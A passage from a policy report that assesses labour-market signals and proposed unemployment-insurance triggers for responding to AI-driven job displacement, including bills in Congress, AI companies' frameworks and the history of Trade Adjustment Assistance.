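A rule combining the payroll gap, the condition on older workers and the household survey would have avoided every known false alarm and would be triggered today. But three conditions chosen to fit four past episodes will almost always fit them. Michaillat's search used 15 recessions and still failed on the next episode. A legislature could reduce the risk of adopting a rule that fits only past episodes by publishing it and running it for two or three years before linking it to spending, but this would delay help if displacement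 came quickly.

### Can forecasts do better?

There is little evidence that people or AI models can forecast employment in particular occupations better than a simple continuation of the trend. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, gave language models Indeed's index of job ads for 2020 to 2023 and had them predict the index for 2024 and 2025 in 55 sectors. Structured instructions made the forecasts steadier, but accuracy varied a lot between sectors and between forecast horizons. A model's training data may also have included information about 2024, which would make its forecasts look better than they are.

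The researchers also tested forecasts of AI-related jobs against figures from a World Economic Forum report that draws on a survey of more than 1,000 employers. A model scored well if it matched the report's estimates, which are not counts of actual jobs.

Forecasts would be most valuable at turning points, when past trends stop holding. A forecast that extended the long fall in software job ads, for example, would have missed the recovery that began in 2025. No forecaster has a record of predicting such turns across many occupations. Forecasts are a reasonable basis for preparing payment systems or planning training, but a trigger that releases money should use data on what has already happened.

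### How the signals compare

The table shows each signal's score on the five tests and whether it is more likely to miss displacement or raise a false alarm. The payroll gap's score for separating AI from other causes takes the earlier recessions into account.

| Signal | Moves early | Prompt and stable | Separates AI | Catches reduced hiring | Hard to distort | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
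| Unemployment rate (Sahm rule) | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Miss |
| Unemployment and vacancies (minimum rule) | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Miss |
| Exposure gap in the household survey | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Miss |
| Official job openings | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | False alarm |
| Online job ads | Fair | Mixed | Poor | Good | Poor | False alarm in 2022, miss in 2026 |
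| Payroll gap for young workers (ADP) | Good | Mixed | Poor in recessions, fair otherwise | Good | Fair | False alarm |
| Government hiring records | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | False alarm |
| Freelance posts and spending | Good for writing and images | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | False alarm for payroll jobs |
| Remote Labor Index | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Either |
| Advertised pay | Unproven | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Miss |
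| Pay of the same workers | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Fair | Miss |
| Labor share | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | False alarm |
| Announced job cuts | Fair | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor | False alarm |
| Layoff notices | Fair | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor | Miss |
| Benefit claims by AI exposure | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Miss |

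## What policy triggers have been proposed, and how would they work?

Every proposal with a numerical threshold uses a measure of unemployment, so none would take effect before unemployment rose. The most detailed triggers are in Democratic bills to reform unemployment insurance. AI companies and think tanks have published broader plans, most of which leave the statistic or the threshold unspecified.

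### Triggers in Congress

In 2025 Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet and Representative Don Beyer introduced a bill that would rewrite Extended Benefits, the program that gives extra weeks of unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes it section by section. The federal government would pay the whole cost instead of half, and any of the first three conditions below would switch on extra weeks in a state:

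| Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|
| State or national unemployment rate (three-month average) of at least 5.5% | 13 |
| National three-month average at least 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months | 13 |
| Insured unemployment rate of at least 5% | 13 |
| Unemployment rate of at least 6.5% | 26 |
| Unemployment rate of at least 7.5% | 39 |
| Unemployment rate of at least 8.5% | 52 |

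The second condition is the Sahm rule. The bill also removes the look-back that ended benefits in Arizona in 2011, when the state's unemployment rate was over 9% but no longer rising. Under the bill, Arizona would have had 52 extra weeks at that rate. Arkansas, which had a rate of 7.0% and no extra weeks in December 2020, would have had 26. When a state's benefits switched off, people already drawing them could finish the weeks they were entitled to.

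The bill's weakness is false alarms. The Sahm condition would have switched on 13 extra weeks in every state in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed. The 5.5% condition would have been on far longer, since the national rate stayed at or above 5.5% from the autumn of 1974 to the spring of 1988. That period included several years of strong growth, but the normal rate of unemployment was higher then. These errors would cost fairly little, because the extra weeks go only to people who are still unemployed after their regular benefits run out.

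The bill's most useful measure for AI displacement is a Jobseeker Allowance, which needs no trigger. It would pay $250 a week for up to 26 weeks to unemployed people whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out, including new entrants and the self-employed. A graduate who missed out on one of the positions the insurer did not advertise could draw up to $6,500 while looking for work, whatever the unemployment rate. The allowance would last longer when unemployment was high, and above 7.5% people with a record of self-employment could claim a supplement that brought it to about 75% of their past earnings.

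In October 2026 Wyden, with Senators Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors, released a draft that builds on the 2025 bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits and would revise the triggers for extended benefits. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, and CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as doubling them. In the 2025 bill, however, the 52 weeks are added to the regular 26, for a total of 78. If the new draft does the same, these reports understate the maximum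 by 26 weeks.

The new draft also includes an AI-specific program, Transition Wages, for people who lose their jobs to technological change and retrain. Blake says its income support would last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report that it could last up to two years. Someone would have to decide which job losses technology had caused, which the rest of the bill does not require.

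The draft was unlikely to advance in a Republican-controlled committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Other bills focus more on training. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax large technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund, according to the statements of support his office released for the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

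### The AI companies' plans

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that sorts policies into three tiers by the unemployment rate. It chose that rate as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance (a temporary top-up for displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs), training grants, tax credits for companies that keep staff and move them into different roles |
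| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid to particular industries, payments to people who have used up benefits or can't find a first job, rules on how fast companies displace workers |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Income support for years, possibly with new taxes, a universal basic income or public funds that own shares in AI companies |

The tiers describe scenarios more than they set thresholds. The framework doesn't specify what should happen at 7% unemployment, when the extra weeks of unemployment benefits under existing law could already have started. The top tier is even vaguer, because "historical peaks" could mean 10.8% (late 1982), 14.8% (April 2020) or about 25% (1933). The lowest of these is less than a percentage point above the second tier.

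Anthropic wants some measures to begin well before any trigger. Investment accounts grow slowly, so they are worth little unless they start years before people need them. The framework also calls for a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag early signals. It lists participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share as figures to watch alongside unemployment, but sets no thresholds for them.

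If the shock were temporary, the government would withdraw support as the labor market recovered. If demand for human work fell for good, the responses would have to become permanent, and some earlier measures, such as tax credits for keeping staff, might do harm by tying income more closely to employment.

OpenAI's April 2026 plan goes further toward automatic rules but gives no numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". According to The Decoder, support would start when certain warning indicators crossed those thresholds and end when conditions stabilized. OpenAI does not name the indicators, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

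The missing numbers matter more in OpenAI's plan than in Anthropic's because OpenAI's trigger would depend on disruption caused by AI, and none of the early signals reliably separates AI from other causes. Support might already be in effect if the trigger used the payroll gap for young workers, but it would not be if the trigger used unemployment.

### Taxes, insurance and acting without a signal

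Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, would use an index of job disruption to trigger a tax on corporate equity. The tax is meant for a situation in which companies soar in value because they have replaced people, while income and payroll tax revenue falls. An index of job losses would also rise in an ordinary recession, when share prices usually drop, so the tax could hit companies at the worst time. Requiring corporate profits or share prices to rise along with job losses would reduce that risk.

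The think tank Third Way prioritizes training in its *AI Disruption Plan*. It argues that skills are the strongest defense against technological disruption, and that American education and job training were designed for an industrial economy. Policymakers could improve training without waiting for a trigger, though planning is hard without knowing which occupations will shrink.

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) details another strategy for protecting workers from AI disruption and estimates its cost. Insurance can pay workers when they lose their jobs, without waiting for a national statistic. But any policy must define the losses it covers, and one that covered only job losses caused by AI would need proof of the cause.

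Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of AI job losses does not excuse failing to pass measures that can help workers today. This is partly an argument against triggers, since waiting for a signal would delay benefits that are worth having in any scenario.

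### How late would they be?

The table applies the numerical thresholds to two hypothetical paths, both starting at 4.0% unemployment. In the first, the rate rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, about as fast as in a severe recession. In the second, it rises by 0.4 percentage points a year. I use three-month averages throughout.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Fast rise | Slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
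| 0.5 points above the 12-month low | 2025 bill | Month 3 | Never |
| 5.5% | 2025 bill, 13 weeks | Month 7 | After 3.8 years |
| 6.5% | Optional test in existing law; 2025 bill, 26 weeks | Month 11 | After 6.3 years |
| 8.5% | 2025 bill, 52 weeks | Month 19 | After 11.3 years |
| 10% | Anthropic's second tier | Month 25 | After 15 years |

On the slow path, with today's labor force, about 10 million more people would be unemployed than at the start by the time the 10% tier took effect. Even on the fast path, it would take effect two years in, long after many of the first people to lose their jobs had used up 26 weeks of benefits. If displacement came mainly through reduced hiring, unemployment might never reach any of these thresholds.

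### Should help depend on the cause?

Several organizations argue that the government should skip AI-specific programs and repair ordinary unemployment insurance. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would take over the job, but radiologists are now in greater demand than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have sent money to a group that didn't need it. Lawmakers could make the same mistake if they use today's payroll data to design a program for 22-year-old programmers.

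The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* raises practical objections to a stand-alone program for workers displaced by AI. Officials would have to write eligibility rules for a cause that is hard to establish, and Congress might fail to renew the program. The institute, a left-leaning think tank, would instead raise unemployment benefits, lengthen them and cover more people, whatever the reason they lost their jobs. NELP supports national standards because most jobless workers don't qualify for benefits and a growing number of states have cut how many weeks they last. An AI program built on that system would have the same gaps.

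The case for separate help is strongest where unemployment insurance doesn't meet workers' needs. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues that the unemployment insurance system, which dates from 1935, is unprepared for AI that affects law, accounting and software engineering at once. Readers of The Argument's article objected that unemployment insurance lasts about half a year, requires weekly job applications and gives nothing to students who never found a first job. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that many eligible people never apply because they find the rules confusing or the process too complicated.

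Most of these are gaps in unemployment insurance that Congress could close for everyone. The Jobseeker Allowance would cover the student whether or not AI took her job. Retraining is the exception, because a laid-off roofer will probably find roofing work when building picks up, while a translator whose field has shrunk for good may need a new occupation. But the difference between them is whether their occupation is recovering, which the government can measure without deciding what caused the decline.

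Some critics oppose any expansion. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such programs have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Anthropic's framework cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage job search. But jobs were scarce in those periods. If a false alarm lengthened benefits when unemployment was 4%, people would have more openings to turn down, so the effect could be larger.

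### The lesson of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried a program in which eligibility depended on the cause of job loss. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The program offered training and extra income support, but workers first had to petition the government, which investigated whether trade was responsible.

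At first the test was so strict that the government approved no petition from workers until 1969. Congress loosened it in 1974, but workers still had to petition as a group, wait for a ruling and then apply individually for help. A later law gave investigators 40 days to decide. Meanwhile, workers who had lost their jobs could draw ordinary unemployment insurance, which required no finding about trade.

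Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people that trade hurt. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared local areas by their exposure to Chinese imports. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments to residents rose by about $58 a person. The program supplied 23 cents of that, compared with $3.42 from unemployment insurance and $8.40 from disability benefits.

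The requirement to prove the cause of their job loss kept most people from getting help, but those who did get it seem to have gained. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to more lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to stricter ones, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. One part of the program, wage insurance for older workers, paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment payments, according to research that Anthropic cites. Trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

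The government stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when the program's authorization ran out, so the Economic Policy Institute's worry about renewal in Congress has a precedent.

Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder than proving that imports did. Investigators could look up imports in customs records and ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Nobody records when software takes over a claims handler's work. If a program had relied on employers' statements in New York's layoff notices, no workers at the first 160 companies would have qualified, because none of those companies said that technology had contributed.

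Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* makes this comparison with OpenAI's plan, which includes aid for displacement in particular industries. It cites a paper by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick that instead proposes expanding help for all unemployed workers. Anthropic's second tier has the same weakness because it includes aid for industries with acute AI displacement. The Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws on Jacob Leibenluft's review of trade aid to argue more broadly that help must match the size of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own path.

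A list of industries or occupations would avoid case-by-case proof. Everyone who lost a job in a listed industry or occupation would qualify automatically, as long as the list was fixed before the layoffs. But the list would have the same problems as exposure scores, including that the choice of weights can change the number of covered workers by tens of millions. Using the list to decide where to send job counselors would be safer than using it to decide who gets money.

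### National or local?

A state or national trigger can miss a local slump. If a city has a quarter of its state's workers, and unemployment doubles from 4% to 8% there but stays at 4% in the rest of the state, the state's rate rises to only 5%, below the 5.5% threshold in the 2025 bill. The bill's test for a 0.5-point rise would not help, because it applies only to the national rate.

Applying that test to each state would solve the problem in this example, since the state's rate rose by a full point. But state figures come from smaller samples and would cross a threshold by chance more often, and city figures are noisier still. Benefit claims are a better local measure because they count actual applications, although they don't cover people who were never hired.

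A trigger needs to be more precise if it sends money to everyone than if it pays only people who have lost work. If a national trigger extends unemployment benefits in a state with little unemployment, the mistake costs little because few people there will have used up their regular weeks. If it instead sends cash to every household, households in that state would receive the full payment.

### Who sets the threshold, and who could distort it?

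Congress can write the threshold into the law, as the 2025 bill does, or let an agency choose it. A threshold in law is harder for an administration to change to save money, but it can become outdated. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the normal unemployment rate fell from 6.2% in 1978 to 4.6% in 2019, so a 5.5% threshold would have been below normal in 1978 and well above it in 2019. The law could instead set the threshold one percentage point above the latest estimate, for example, which would have been about 7.2% in 1978 and 5.6% in 2019. Officials would have to use the estimate as first published, because the office later revises its past estimates.

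Tying money to a statistic also puts pressure on the people who produce it. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. An administration could influence a trigger without falsifying figures by delaying a release, cutting a survey's budget or changing a definition. A law could require the agency to publish its method in advance, keep using the old method alongside any new one for a year, and specify a substitute statistic for months without data.

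An administration can also restrict the benefits a trigger provides without changing the trigger itself. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026) reports that a proposed federal rule would require claimants to do more job searches each week. Extra weeks of benefits help less if people lose them for sending too few applications, and the problem would be worse in an occupation with few openings left.

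Companies and claimants can do little to change the national unemployment rate. If laid-off workers get the same benefits whatever reason the employer gives, there is also no incentive to relabel jobs or blame AI.

### When should support end?

A trigger needs a rule for switching off, which is harder to write for AI displacement because the jobs may not come back. Policymakers need to consider both how long the program stays active and how long each person remains eligible.

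If AI permanently raised unemployment from 4% to 6%, the 2025 bill's test for a rapid rise would soon switch off, but its 5.5% condition would keep 13 extra weeks of benefits available indefinitely. The program would become permanent without Congress having voted to make it so. If the bill used a moving baseline, as existing law does, the extra weeks would end after unemployment had stayed high for a few years.

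A trigger that stays on helps each new group of unemployed people, but no one can draw benefits for longer than the maximum. A claims handler who lost her job at 6% unemployment could draw 26 regular weeks and 13 extra ones. After those 39 weeks, she would get nothing more from this program, even with the trigger still on.

For a lasting shock, Anthropic proposes lengthening benefits and gradually moving everyone toward the same amount. Payments in proportion to old wages make sense while people look for similar jobs, but after several years they would give a former lawyer more than a former receptionist even though neither has their old job.

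A review clause would be a more modest remedy. If a trigger had been on for three years in a row, the law could require Congress to vote on whether to make the support permanent, change it or phase it out. Payments would continue until Congress voted, which would avoid lapses like those of 2020.

### Matching the response to the signal

An early signal with many false alarms can still be useful if it starts something cheap. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of acting on a real alarm and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when:

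p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

With invented costs and benefits in the same units:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false (C) | Benefit if it is real (B) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare payment systems and contact workers in exposed jobs | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Add weeks of unemployment benefits | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Tax automation | 12 | 12 | 50% |

A single signal that is right 30% of the time, as in the earlier example of a rare event, would justify the first two responses but not the third. Faster displacement or a more harmful tax than assumed would change the numbers, but probably not the order.

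How easily a policy can be reversed also matters. A state can stop sending counselors to an area within weeks, but a company that has moved its software team abroad to avoid a tax is unlikely to move it back when the trigger switches the tax off. Anthropic's proposed rules on the pace of displacement would also be hard to undo. Its framework reserves them for the second tier and requires that they apply to all companies equally.

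The payroll gap for young workers could therefore trigger preparations and targeted outreach now, while longer benefits would begin only after unemployment rose or a second signal confirmed the first. Some help for new entrants would have to come earlier, because reduced hiring may never raise the unemployment rate. An allowance that is always available avoids this problem.

### Who is watching the data?

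Governments have begun to set up bodies that could administer a trigger, though none can act automatically. California is furthest along in collecting data, with its claims tracker and the more detailed layoff notices due from July 2027, but officials or legislators still have to decide whether the data justify a payment.

Britain's AI Economics Institute and the European Union's expert group can likewise inform decisions but not make them. Ministers and Parliament set British benefits, and EU countries run their own unemployment insurance. This division lets researchers revise a method without changing anyone's income, but it also means that governments could fail to act on a clear warning.

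Sahm's weaker version of her rule, in which the trigger only prompts a vote, is a compromise. For AI displacement, a required vote would be less risky than automatic spending because nobody yet knows how often the signals are wrong. It would work only if the payment systems were ready, since people might otherwise wait two months for the money even after a quick vote.
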